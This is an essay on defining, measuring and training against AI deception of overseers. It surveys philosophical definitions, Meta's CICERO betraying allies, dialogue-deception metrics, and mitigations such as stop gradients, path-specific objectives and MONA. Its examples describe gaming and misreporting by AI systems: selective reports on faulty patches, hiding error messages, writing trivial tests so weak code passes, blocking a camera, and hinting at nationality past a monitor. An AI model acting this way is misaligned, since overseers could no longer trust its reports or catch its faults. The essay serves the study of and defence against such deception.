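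Language models are in the second group. They learn by predicting text, and much of that text depends on what its writers and characters know, want and believe. In a story where Harold hasn't heard that the food truck has moved, a model will predict the next sentence better if it can infer that he will walk to the old location. It might do this with shallow patterns instead of a general theory of mind, but training rewards it for predicting people either way. If explicit discussions of psychology were removed from the training text, a model could still learn much the same things from the remaining arguments, jokes, excuses and negotiations.

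Developers often train language models further on people's judgments of their answers, which gives the models more information about what people approve of. So a ban on human models would affect how language models learn to be useful assistants as well as how they learn language. *Observation Interference* (2024) cites two experimental studies in which training on human judgments taught language models to mislead people.

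A developer could use a narrower restriction that excludes only training material about safety tests and overseers. The model could still learn how people misunderstand algebra or software, so it would keep most of its ability to teach. It might also be less likely to recognize a planted fault as a test. But training it on an overseer's judgments would still teach it something about that overseer, and with web access it could read about common tests later. The restriction also wouldn't prevent a human simulator from developing, because a simulator can mislead an overseer using only general knowledge of what people conclude from what they see.

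## The line at false beliefs, intended or produced

A ban on modeling people would rule out tutoring as well as deception. Under a more familiar standard, a system may predict what its overseer will believe, as long as the overseer doesn't end up believing something false. Many philosophers add that, to count as deception, the speaker must intend the false belief. AI researchers often drop that requirement because they disagree about whether AI systems have intentions.

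### Deceiving on purpose

The Oxford English Dictionary defines deceiving as causing someone to believe what is false. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the philosopher James Edwin Mahon explains why this is too broad. By that definition, a white object that looks red in a certain light deceives whoever sees it. Steffi also deceives Paul if she tells him about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and he assumes she means C. S. Lewis. The traditional definition excludes both cases because it defines deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false.

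On this view, deceiving differs from explaining in the selection rule. Steffi chose her words without expecting them to mislead Paul. The approval-seeking system from the patch example had already detected the fault, and it sent its selective report because that would make the reviewer 85% confident in the patch. On a natural reading of the definition, this is deception, because the system intentionally causes a belief that it has evidence against. This holds even though the system doesn't favor false beliefs in particular and would also try to raise the reviewer's confidence in a sound patch.

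A speaker can lie without deceiving anyone. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, fascist guards ask a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, where his comrade Gris is hiding. Ibbieta thinks Gris is with his cousins but tells the guards that he is in the cemetery, and they find him there. Ibbieta lied, but he didn't deceive the guards about where Gris was, because a lie deceives only if it succeeds. An overseer would still want to know about a failed attempt, since it reveals the same selection rule as a successful one. Apollo Research's definition covers such failures because it requires only an attempt.

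One of several changes philosophers have proposed to the traditional definition, which Thomas Carson stated in 2010, doesn't require the deceiver to believe that the claim is false. Suppose Michael convinces Gertrude that a dangerous bridge is safe when he has no idea whether it is. On this version, he has deceived her because he didn't believe what he led her to believe. A system that vouches for a patch it never checked is in the same position as Michael.

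Mahon adds that a deceiver has to cause the false belief through evidence. Andrew doesn't deceive Ben if he makes him believe in English vampires by operating on his brain, but he does if he writes a book that claims to prove they exist and the book convinces Ben.

Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan proposed the widest definition in their 1977 article *The Intent to Deceive*. They count it as deception to make someone keep a false belief, lose a true one, or fail to gain a true one, whether by acting or by merely letting it happen. Despite the title, they also allow for unintentional deception, so Steffi does deceive Paul under their definition.

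### Deceiving without intention

In *AI Deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023) define deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve some outcome other than truth. They don't require a system to have beliefs or goals. For managing risk, they think it matters more whether a system's behavior follows a pattern that people would call deceptive in a human.

One of their examples is CICERO, a system that Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, in which players form alliances and break them. Meta had tried to train CICERO to be honest. Playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then told England that it would help defend England if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany that they were ready to attack. The order of the messages rules out a sincere promise that CICERO later abandoned.

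Park and colleagues argue that false beliefs of this kind are too closely tied to what a system gains from them to be coincidences. They also think there are good arguments that some current systems have beliefs and goals, because many philosophers identify such states by the role they play in producing behavior. But their definition doesn't depend on whether systems have these states. Even if language models only play roles, as some researchers hold, they can still learn to play deceptive ones.

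Park and colleagues use the phrase "some outcome other than truth" to cover winning games, pleasing users and imitating text. They therefore classify a language model's repetition of common misconceptions, such as the idea that cracking one's knuckles may cause arthritis, as deception. A person who repeated the same thing after hearing it for years would just be wrong. Apollo Research's narrower definition excludes this kind of imitation.

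A more formal definition comes from a survey by Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*. They borrow from research on animal signals, where biologists can describe a false signal without knowing what the animal intends. A system sends a signal Y, the receiver forms a belief X, and the receiver then takes an action A. The signal is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

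- The action A benefits the system, or could benefit it, now or later.
- The action A is a reasonable response for someone who believes X.
- The belief X differs from what the system itself believes.

When a reviewer approves a faulty patch after reading a selective report, all three conditions hold if the system gains from the approval and has detected the fault. The third condition compares the receiver's belief with the system's belief, not with the facts. Ibbieta would therefore have deceived the guards, since he thought Gris was somewhere else. But this comparison requires finding out what a system believes, a problem that dropping intention was meant to avoid. The same survey's definition of sustained deception instead compares the receiver's beliefs with the actual state of the world.

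### Hard cases

The table applies the three definitions to seven cases. "Intended" is the traditional definition, "systematic" is Park and colleagues' definition, and "beneficial" is Chen and colleagues' definition.

| Case | Intended | Systematic | Beneficial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paltering | Deception | Deception, if it is a pattern | Deception, if the speaker gains |
| White lie | Deception | Deception, if it is a pattern | Deception, if the speaker gains |
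| Honest error | Not deception | Not deception, unless a pattern of errors serves another outcome | Not deception |
| Human simulator's report on a faulty patch | Not deception | Deception | Deception, if the model counts as knowing of the fault |
| Silence that leaves the listener undecided | Not deception | Not deception | Deception, if the speaker gains |
| True belief that serves a bad end | Not deception | Not deception | Not deception, if the speaker shares the belief |
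| Simplified lesson | Deception | Not deception, if the teacher aims at understanding | Deception, if the teacher gains |

Paltering, or misleading someone with true statements, causes little trouble for any of the three definitions. John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary replies that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for two weeks, which is true, but she was on a date with him the night before. She hasn't lied on the traditional account, which requires a statement the speaker believes to be false. All three definitions still agree that she has deceived John if he concludes that she hasn't seen Valentino, because they concern what he comes to believe. How a rational listener should respond to selective evidence is a separate problem.

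White lies are also deceptive on the traditional definition. Teresa asks her husband Jacobo whether her new dress looks good, and he says yes although he thinks it is ugly. His kindness may excuse the lie, but Teresa still ends up with a false belief about his opinion. The definition from Chen and colleagues is less clear about white lies. If someone comforts a dying person with a falsehood and gains nothing by it, the benefit condition seems to fail. We could count satisfying the speaker's wish to comfort as a benefit, but then any successful signal would benefit its sender and the condition would exclude nothing.

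The legal philosopher Hugo Grotius thought instead that a person who comforts a sick friend with a falsehood doesn't lie in the strict sense, because the friend can be presumed to consent. An overseer might similarly agree to some tact about its own work, but it probably wouldn't consent to false reassurance about the work it is inspecting, even if the system meant it kindly. A polite formula such as "Madam is not at home" doesn't need this excuse when the visitor understands it to mean that she doesn't want company.

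Considering intention helps most in separating honest error from deception. Suppose a model overlooks a fault and tells the reviewer that the patch is sound. This mistake would count as deception under both the dictionary definition and Chisholm and Feehan's. The traditional definition and the one from Chen and colleagues exclude it, because the reviewer ends up believing what the model believes.

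An error can become strategic without any change in its wording. A model might invent a reference once because it lacks the real one. If users reward invented references and training makes the model produce them more often, they are harder to call mistakes. Chen and colleagues propose three signs that a false statement has become strategic. It appears more often when the system gains more from it, it recurs in similar situations, and experiments show that it changes what receivers believe and do. A developer could test for the first sign by removing the reward for approval and checking whether the false statements become less common.

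The human simulator, which reports whatever a person would believe, is the best argument for dropping intention from the definition of deception. It doesn't choose messages for their effects, so it is hard to find in it an intention to mislead. But its false reports are systematic, because training rewarded agreement with people instead of truth. The definition from Park and colleagues covers this case, while the traditional definition doesn't.

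It is hard to decide when silence counts as deception. Suppose the model finds the fault and says nothing, and the reviewer stays at 50%. Mahon would say that the model has kept the reviewer in the dark but hasn't deceived them, since not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from believing that it is Riga. Chisholm and Feehan would call the silence deceptive because the reviewer goes without a true belief. Joseph Ellin, in *Joseph Ellin's Definition of Lying*, takes a position between them, counting deliberate withholding as deception if it misleads the other person into a false conclusion.

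Under Ellin's position, the verdict depends on what the reviewer expects. A reviewer who assumes that the model reports every fault it finds will take silence to mean that it found none. In a 1987 California case, prospective juror Eric Luis Meza stayed silent and didn't raise his hand when lawyers questioned the group. The court treated his silence as a negative answer, and he was guilty of perjury. An overseer could adopt the same rule by specifying which findings a model must report. Silence about one of those findings would then count as a denial, but the model wouldn't have to volunteer everything it knows.

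A model can also induce a true belief for a bad purpose. Suppose it truthfully tells the reviewer that one patch is sound, in order to end the review before the reviewer opens another file. If the reviewer concludes that nothing else needs checking, the model has paltered. If the reviewer knows about the other file but runs out of time, the reviewer may hold no false belief. In that case none of the three definitions applies, which seems correct, because the model has steered the reviewer without deceiving them. An overseer who wants to exclude this behavior needs a rule about the system's aims, or about how it influences people, in addition to one about false beliefs.

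Simplified teaching is the hardest case for the traditional definition. A child thinks the sun goes around the Earth, and a teacher explains that the Earth travels around the sun in a circle. The teacher knows the orbit is really an ellipse. She has intentionally caused a belief she knows is false, so by the traditional definition she has deceived the child, even though the child now understands the solar system much better.

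One defense is that speakers sometimes accept a falsehood together because it helps them communicate something true. Mahon repeats an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker in which two party guests discuss "the man drinking a martini" although both know the drink isn't a martini. But the child doesn't know about the pretense, so this defense works only if the teacher says she is simplifying. Park and colleagues' definition offers a better defense, since a teacher who chooses the circle to improve the child's understanding is pursuing truth. If she chooses it to get through the lesson faster, however, the same words might count as deception.

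### Accuracy before and after

Another way to clear the teacher of deception is to compare the listener's overall accuracy before and after the exchange. The child was wrong about which body moves and is now wrong only about the shape of the orbit. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses this comparison to measure deception in conversations between language models.

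They describe the world as a list φ of features, each either true (1) or false (0). If b₀ is the listener's set of beliefs at the start and bₙ is the set after n messages from the speaker, their score is

R = (‖φ − bₙ‖ − ‖φ − b₀‖) / n

The double bars mean the distance between the two lists, which is the sum of the differences on each feature. The score is positive if the conversation moved the listener away from the truth and negative if it moved the listener closer. Abdulhai and colleagues call the score belief misalignment, although that term would more naturally describe the distance after the exchange, ‖φ − bₙ‖, than the change in distance.

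The patch example shows why the measure needs a direction. The patch is faulty, so φ is 0, and the reviewer starts at 0.50.

| Message | Belief afterwards | Size of change | Distance from truth | Change in distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full report | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | −0.40 |
| Selective report | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.85 | +0.35 |
| Silence | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The honest report moves the reviewer's belief by 0.40 and the misleading one moves it by 0.35, so the honest report looks worse if we measure only the size of the change. Measuring how far the belief ends up from the truth ranks them correctly, with 0.10 for the honest report and 0.85 for the misleading one.

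Abdulhai and colleagues found the same problem in an earlier measure called deceptive regret, which averages the size of the changes in a listener's beliefs. In one of their dialogues, a house buyer starts out wrong about two of five features, and an honest seller corrects both over three messages. The belief misalignment score is (0 − 2)/3, or about −0.67, which is close to the lowest score the task usually produces. But the buyer's estimates shift back and forth during the dialogue, so deceptive regret is 2, which is high for that task.

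Comparing accuracy before and after a message can miss a harmful lie. Suppose a buyer is wrong about three of a house's five features. A seller corrects all three but lies about the basement, the only feature the buyer needs. The score improves because the buyer is now wrong about only one feature. Weighting the features by their importance to the buyer would help. So would comparing the buyer's new beliefs with those the best available message would have produced, instead of with the buyer's earlier beliefs. This could separate the seller, who could have told the truth about the basement, from the teacher, who may have had no way to explain an ellipse to a small child.

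By the same comparison, silence about the faulty patch leaves the reviewer 0.40 further from the truth than the full report would, even though the reviewer's belief doesn't change. For the selective report, the difference is 0.75.

A model that tries to minimize the expected distance between a reviewer's belief and the truth has an incentive to overstate its confidence when it is uncertain. Suppose it is 70% sure that a patch is sound. The expected distance is 0.30 if it makes the reviewer completely certain that the patch is sound, and 0.42 if it makes the reviewer 70% confident. Squaring the distance removes this incentive, because the expected squared distance is 0.30 for a certain reviewer and 0.21 for one who is 70% confident. The problem doesn't arise in the experiments by Abdulhai and colleagues when the speaker knows every feature, but it would for a model reporting on its own imperfect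 checks.

### Measuring deception in dialogue

Abdulhai and colleagues generated about 24,500 conversations across four tasks. One language model plays the speaker and another plays the listener.

- A seller tries to get a buyer to come to a house showing. The features include whether the house is big and whether the neighborhood is quiet.
- A nutritionist tries to persuade a patient to adopt habits that raise energy levels.
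- A charity worker asks someone to donate up to $2. The charity passes on 65% of donations to children, while its competitors pass on more than 80%.
- Two players divide books, hats and balls, and each has private values for the items.

Abdulhai and colleagues had eight models play the speaker: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, four versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral Instruct. They ran the models with ordinary instructions and with instructions to be truthful, to deceive or to succeed at all costs. A language model then scored the conversations on five measures, including belief misalignment, for which it estimated what the listener believed as the conversation went on.

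Twenty people rated 60 of the conversations from 1 to 5 for deceptiveness, and their ratings were used to find out which measure best matched human opinion.

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | 0.788 |
| Deceptive regret | 0.738 |
| Share of messages judged deceptive | 0.672 |
| Share of messages judged false | 0.609 |
| Average deception rating from the judging model | 0.584 |

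The lead over deceptive regret is small for a sample of only 60 conversations. If each conversation counts as one data point, a standard 95% confidence interval for the top correlation runs from about 0.67 to 0.87.

To calculate the share of deceptive messages, the researchers asked the judging model, "Does this response intend to deceive the other agent?" Human ratings agreed more closely with a measure of how the listener's beliefs changed than with the model's judgments of intent. People may judge deception partly by its effects, or a language model may just be poor at recognizing intent.

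An invented customer-support conversation shows what the belief-based measure can add. A customer asks whether a laptop has a touchscreen. It doesn't, but instead of answering, the agent praises its "vibrant, responsive panel". By the end, the customer believes the laptop has all five features they want, when it has only two. The judging model flagged no messages as deceptive, but belief misalignment was 0.6. That figure equals the share of features the customer has wrong at the end, so it seems to measure the final distance from the truth rather than the change over the conversation.

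### The reported rates

Abdulhai and colleagues report that language models deceive in about 26% of dialogue turns even when their instructions seem harmless, and that models trained on human feedback deceive "at a rate of 43% on average." They don't show how they calculated either figure. Averaging their results across the four tasks gives 0.263 for the share of messages judged deceptive and 0.426 for belief misalignment, which suggests where the two figures come from. If so, the 43% is an average score on a different scale from the 26%, and it doesn't mean that models deceived people 43% of the time.

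The belief misalignment scores are hard to interpret because Abdulhai and colleagues convert them to a range from 0 to 1 without saying how. For the house task, they say the original scores generally run from −1 to 0.5. If the conversion is linear, a conversation that did not change the accuracy of the buyer's beliefs would score about 0.67. The average for the house task is 0.42, so a typical conversation may have made the buyer's beliefs more accurate, even though the researchers describe scores at this level as considerable deception.

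The effect of feedback training also varies by task. After instruction tuning, the larger Llama model's score on the house task rose from 0.20 to 0.67, while the smaller Llama model's score on the nutrition task fell from 0.44 to 0.13. Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that tuned models deceive more when deception helps them succeed, citing the house and bargaining tasks. But on the bargaining task, the smaller Llama model's score fell from 0.33 to 0.16 and the larger one's stayed at 0.31. Across all four tasks, the six tuned models average 0.41 and the two untuned ones 0.43.

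Instructions to deceive raised the score by up to 0.31, which appears to be the source of the reported 31% increase. On the house task, however, the larger tuned Llama scored 0.68 with ordinary instructions, 0.47 when told to lie and 0.75 when told to be honest. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the honest version may have overcorrected, for instance by adding too many caveats. Alternatively, the score may partly measure something other than deception.

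They then trained the smaller Llama model as a seller using reinforcement learning, rewarding it for lowering belief misalignment over whole conversations instead of single messages. The best version scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard tuned model, a reduction of 77.6%. This figure applies only to the house task. If the scale is linear, the standard model's messages already made the buyer more accurate, and the trained model's messages did so about three times as much. That would be a large gain in informativeness, but it would be misleading to say that training removed 77.6% of deception.

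The trained seller also did worse at its task, earning a task reward of 0.40 compared with 0.53 for the standard model. Abdulhai and colleagues don't consider this a significant sacrifice, and results varied widely between conversations. Ordinary fine-tuning on a filtered set of conversations reduced belief misalignment to 0.25 while keeping the task reward at 0.52, so a developer who cared about both might prefer it.

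### Simulated listeners and real overseers

The listeners in these conversations were language models with no instructions to suspect deception. An overseer has reason to be suspicious, and might discount vague praise that a naive buyer would accept. The human participants only read and rated conversations, so no person's beliefs were measured. The eight speaker models all date from 2024 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence of how often current models deceive.

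Two of the researchers' own examples suggest that the estimates of listeners' beliefs are unreliable. In one, a charity worker talks at length about a planned community kitchen and never mentions that the charity hasn't yet helped 100 children. Abdulhai and colleagues give the conversation a score of 0.25 because, they say, the omission misled the donor. But the donor believed from the start that the charity had helped 100 children, so this belief adds nothing to a score that measures change. The score is positive because, by the end, the donor supposedly no longer believes in the kitchen and has become wrongly pessimistic about the charity's costs.

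In the other example, a nutritionist calls exercise one of the best ways to gain energy. The patient doesn't want to exercise, and the judging model records the patient as believing that exercise doesn't help. The model may have confused what the patient wants with what the patient believes. This entry accounts for half of the conversation's positive score.

The charity example also shows that the measure has a flaw that better estimates wouldn't fix. Chisholm and Feehan count keeping a false belief alive as deception, but a measure of change scores it zero because the belief doesn't change. An overseer who already trusts a faulty system is in the donor's position. The system can leave that trust uncorrected without moving the overseer's beliefs further from the truth. To catch this, a measure has to compare the overseer's final belief with the belief a full report would have produced.

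Training on belief misalignment creates a further risk because the researchers used the same kind of model-based estimate to reward the seller and to evaluate it. A seller could improve its score by learning what makes the judging model record accurate beliefs, whether or not a human buyer would be better informed.

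## The line between using beliefs and optimizing them

Some definitions of deception depend on whether the overseer ends up with false beliefs. Another proposal depends on what the system is trying to change: a system is deceptive if it tries to make its overseer think the work is good instead of trying to make the work good. The system may still predict its overseer's beliefs as accurately as it can, as long as it doesn't choose actions for their effect on those beliefs.

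Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, express the contrast mathematically. They study people who judge an AI system after seeing only part of what it did. G(s) is the true value of a sequence of events s, and G_obs(s) is the value a person would expect it to have, given what they saw. A policy π, meaning a rule for what to do in each situation, then has two average scores:

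J(π) = E[G(s)]

J_obs(π) = E[G_obs(s)]

A system that maximizes J_obs instead of J makes its work look good rather than be good. In one example from Lang and colleagues, an assistant installs software and can hide the error messages. If the user takes a lack of errors as a good sign, hiding them raises J_obs but not J. The two scores would agree if the user knew the assistant's exact policy and reasoned perfectly about it, but Lang and colleagues consider that unrealistic.

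Let J be a policy's true expected return and J_obs the expected return as a human evaluator judges it from observations. "When Your AIs Deceive You" proves that if the same events always look the same to the evaluator, a policy that is best by J_obs but not by J must make its results look better than they are, give up true return to make a good impression, or both. A policy does the second when, for instance, it fills the screen with verbose logs. This fault is harder to condemn, because explaining something carefully also takes effort and is meant to leave an impression.

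### A stop gradient in the world model

In neural network training, a stop gradient lets a calculation use a value but keeps training from adjusting whatever produced it. Hubinger, posting as evhub, uses the term for a restriction on a system's own planning and credits the analogy to Garrabrant. The system's world model still represents the restricted variable, but its search for good actions ignores any benefit from changing that variable.

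Hubinger had in mind a system that is indifferent to whether people modify it or shut it off. A model could be similarly indifferent to what its overseer believes. It would still predict that a selective report would make the reviewer 85% confident in a faulty patch, but it wouldn't treat that as a reason to send the report.

Hubinger argues that such restrictions could be common, even though they may sound unnatural. A system that cares about the world has a reason to correct its world model when the model is wrong, but no reason to change the world to match the model. For example, a navigation system that learns of a closed road updates its map and doesn't try to get the road reopened. This shows that a system can adjust one side of a mismatch and leave the other alone, but not that ordinary training would produce such a restriction for an overseer's beliefs, especially if training rewards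 approval.

The restriction might also not carry over to what the system creates. A model that ignores its effect on the reviewer could still write a reporting program that chooses words for their effect on the reviewer. Hubinger suggests that when the model searches over policies, the overseer could check that it accepts only those with the same stop gradient.

He also proposes using a stop gradient to make a system myopic, so that it considers only the current question. His example is a model trained to imitate a person who can consult the model. If the model optimized for its future accuracy, it might give the person blank answers, because a person without help is easier to predict. A myopic model would only optimize how closely its current answer matches the person's. In the comments on the post, Abram Demski objected that a system with a one-second horizon would still use up all the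 world's resources in the first half-second if that helped it in the second. He also compared altering a system's objective to locking the system in a box, since in both cases the designers have to guess how something smarter than them will get around an obstacle.

### Scoring an action with one effect removed

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes a way to train a system so that it has no incentive to control a chosen variable. The paper calls part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it. Its example is a person's political beliefs, and an overseer's opinion of a system's work seems to qualify too.

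They represent the problem with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows show what affects what. In a simple diagram for the patch, A is the system's action, S is the state of the code, Z is the reviewer's belief and U is the system's reward.

| Objective | Arrows in the diagram |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | A → S, A → Z, S → Z, S → U, Z → U |
| Path-specific | A → S, S → U, Z → U |

A system can have an incentive to control a variable only if arrows lead from its action through that variable to its reward. With the ordinary objective, the path from action to belief to reward (A → Z → U) gives the system a reason to change the reviewer's belief. The path-specific objective removes every arrow into Z, which breaks this path. The belief still affects the reward, but the objective doesn't count the system's effect on the belief.

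The cut exists only in the calculation that scores the action, since real actions still affect real reviewers. Apart from a constant that is the same for every action, the score is

U_path(a) = U(a, π, Z_ā)

Here a is the action under consideration and π is the policy the system expects to follow afterwards. Z_ā is the value the delicate variable would have had if the system had taken a default action ā instead. The designers can estimate Z_ā by simulating a trusted default policy, by using a rule for how the variable usually changes, or by assuming it stays the same.

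Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person blocks it, and the agent can push that person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. A path-specific agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long path. But if the person falls into the river for some other reason, the path-specific agent takes the short path.

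A system with the same restriction on beliefs would not create misplaced trust, but it would use any it found. If a reviewer already believed a faulty patch was sound, the system could submit the patch and would have no reason to correct the mistake.

Removing an incentive also doesn't remove the influence. In a simulated article-recommendation service, users became more interested in the topics they were shown. Path-specific training slowed this drift in their preferences without making the recommendations meaningfully less accurate, but some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused some. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say their method is safe only if the delicate variable is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to do harm. Reviewers are probably not stable in this sense, since a report that happens to be short and confident can mislead them even if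 nobody chose it for that reason.

Designers also need a causal diagram, a decision about which variables are delicate, and a way to observe those variables, which is hard when they are beliefs. When an action has effects over several time steps, designers can't determine from experiments alone how much of the reward came through the delicate variable, so they have to use a simulation or make further assumptions.

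### What MONA adds

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, avoid the need to observe beliefs by limiting how far ahead training rewards a system for planning. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for everything that follows from it, including approval the system wins later. MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains the system to choose the action a in state s that maximizes

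r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a)

The immediate reward is r_I, and the approval reward, r_A, is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The system can still learn long-term plans, but only those whose steps look useful to the overseer in advance.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that this removes the incentive to control later states and rewards. It leaves an incentive to control the current approval, for instance by making a human rater think an action will turn out well. MONA therefore wouldn't stop a model from sending a selective report, which takes only one step, but it could stop a model from first writing easy tests and then writing a poor patch that passes them.

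The MONA paper tested almost this case. A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code that had to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very simple tests, and its code passed them but did badly on a hidden set of better tests. The model trained with MONA scored lower on the training reward but higher on the hidden tests.

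This protection depends on where the approval comes from. If the overseer waits to see how an action turns out before approving it, MONA turns back into ordinary reinforcement learning. If the overseer uses a trained model to predict approval, the system may learn much less. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, studied a small grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole but can block a camera and score twice. In the data released with the original experiments, the agent cheated 91.5% of the time under ordinary training. Under MONA with perfect approval, it never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. In Heath's best run with a learned approver, the agent also never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so the agent may not have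 had enough practice.

### Repairing the patch

So far, the model in the patch example could only choose what to report. Suppose it can also repair the fault, which subtracts 0.20 from its score, and that a full report then makes the reviewer 95% confident. The reviewer approves the patch with probability equal to their confidence. The table compares a system that scores 1 for any approval with one that scores 1 only for an approved patch that works. The last two columns show the scores for the same actions with the reviewer's belief frozen at 50%.

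| Action | Approval | Approved and working | Approval, belief frozen | Approved and working, belief frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full report on faulty patch | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Selective report on faulty patch | 0.85 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Silence about faulty patch | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Repair, then full report | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Repair, then silence | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

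The approval-seeker sends the selective report because it gets 0.85 for that and would get only 0.75 for repairing the patch and explaining the repair. It would repair the patch if the penalty for doing so were less than 0.10. The system that needs a working patch repairs it and sends the full report.

Freezing the reviewer's belief removes the approval-seeker's reason to mislead, but also its reason to repair the patch, since a repair no longer makes approval more likely. The other system still repairs the patch, because doing so scores 0.30 instead of 0. But neither system has any reason to explain its work, because every message now scores the same. If writing a report took even a little effort, neither would write one, and the reviewer would reject half of the repaired patches.

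The frozen value also affects which faults the outcome-seeking system repairs. At 50%, it makes any repair that subtracts less than 0.50 from its score, whereas without the freeze the limit would be 0.95. If the designers took a full report on the unrepaired patch as the default, they would freeze the belief at 10%. A repair would then score 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10, so the system would leave the fault alone.

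The column for approved, working patches also requires someone who can tell whether a patch works. A developer who could easily tell wouldn't need the report. The developer could wait for failures in use and base the reward on them, but MONA is designed to avoid rewards that depend on outcomes.

### Honest persuaders and deceptive outcome-seekers

A tutor properly aims to change what a learner believes. The teacher in Shafto's model would have no basis for choosing examples if the learner's confidence could not change. An honest report to an overseer also aims to change what the overseer believes.

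*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) shows this drawback in a small game. A sender sees a number that is 0, 1 or 2, and a receiver who can't see it bets on what it is. The sender usually earns something when the receiver bets correctly, but one time in ten it could earn more by making the receiver bet wrongly. An ordinary sender learns to report honestly except in those cases. A sender trained with a path-specific objective, which cuts the link from its message to the receiver's bet, learns nothing, because it can earn a reward only by influencing the receiver.

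The slogan about making the work good also fails in the other direction, because a system that pursues an outcome may deceive people to get it. In another game from the same paper, a defender is strong 90% of the time and weak otherwise, and an attacker wants to attack only a weak defender. The defender earns 2 if it avoids an attack, plus 1 if it stands firm when strong or retreats when weak. If the attacker attacks only defenders that retreat, an honest defender, which stands firm only when strong, averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. One that always stands firm averages 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 2 = 2.9. The defender's payoff doesn't depend directly on beliefs, but it still gains by making the attacker think it is strong.

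Path-specific training does stop this deception. The defender wants to avoid an attack and can do so only by influencing the attacker's decision. Once training cuts that link, the defender acts according to its type. Outcome-seeking deceivers are therefore much less of a problem for a mechanism that freezes beliefs than for the slogan.

A language model did something similar in the MONA experiments. It had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the rewritten text alone. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hint at nationality through tone, describing the same finances favorably for a Welsh applicant and skeptically for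 an English one. Its decisions became more accurate than they could have been without these hints.

This may not have been an attempt to fool the monitor, though. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, rewarding the model for mentioning nationality, and it still used hints. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training. The experiment therefore shows that rewarding outcomes can produce a hidden channel, but it is weaker evidence that the model hid the channel because of the overseer.

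The table gives an example of each combination.

| What the system selects for | Honest | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| A belief | A tutor picks the example that best conveys the right answer | An approval-seeker sends a selective report on a faulty patch |
| An outcome | A system that needs a working patch repairs it and reports fully | A weak defender stands firm to avoid an attack |

A human simulator doesn't choose messages for their effects, so it doesn't fit in the table, and no test for optimizing the overseer's beliefs would flag it.

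Sahbane and colleagues propose shielding as an alternative to cutting the link. During training, a program rejects any improved policy that meets a definition of deception. The definition is a causal version of the traditional one, except that the sender must intend to cause the receiver's decision rather than the false belief. Shielding produced the best honest policy in both games, including the one where path-specific training failed. But the program had to check every possible situation, which is practical only in tiny games, and shielding needed a safe policy to start from.

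The freeze could also apply to only part of the system. With the reviewer's belief frozen at 50%, one component could decide what work to do, and it would repair the patch. A separate component could then choose the report that brings the reviewer closest to the truth. Together they would repair the patch and explain it, for the full 0.75. But the reporting component would still have to optimize a belief, and its developers would need some way to reward accuracy in cases they can't check.

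### Truth and usefulness

If a system may try to influence beliefs, it needs a standard for doing so well. One candidate is accuracy, and another is whether the listener then makes better decisions. Sumers, Ho, Griffiths and Hawkins (2023), cited in *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (2024), discuss how to reconcile the two. They treat truthfulness as an epistemic utility, concerning the listener's beliefs, and relevance as a decision-theoretic utility, concerning the listener's choices.

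Judging a statement by its usefulness captures some things that judging it by accuracy alone misses. If a patch fails on one input in 9,700, "about one in 10,000" is slightly false but close enough for a reviewer who accepts up to one in 1,000. A complete list of the inputs that work would be true but wouldn't help the reviewer.

But a speaker who cares only about usefulness will sometimes lie. Suppose a patch is sound, but a testing tool gives a warning that the model has correctly identified as harmless. If the model mentions the warning in its report, the reviewer will misunderstand it, and the chance of approval will be only 60%. If the model denies that there was a warning, the chance will be 95%. Approval is the right decision, so the lie is more useful.

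A weighted average of the two standards doesn't reliably prevent this. Suppose a true report scores 1 for truthfulness and a false one 0, and usefulness is the chance of a correct decision. The model will lie if truthfulness has a weight below about 26%. If the decision matters ten times as much, that threshold rises to about 78%. A developer could instead require every statement to be true and let the model choose the most useful report that qualifies. In this case, the model might do best to explain why the warning is harmless. For the faulty patch, the rule would favor the full report over the selective one, because usefulness now means a correct decision instead of an approval.

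### Regret

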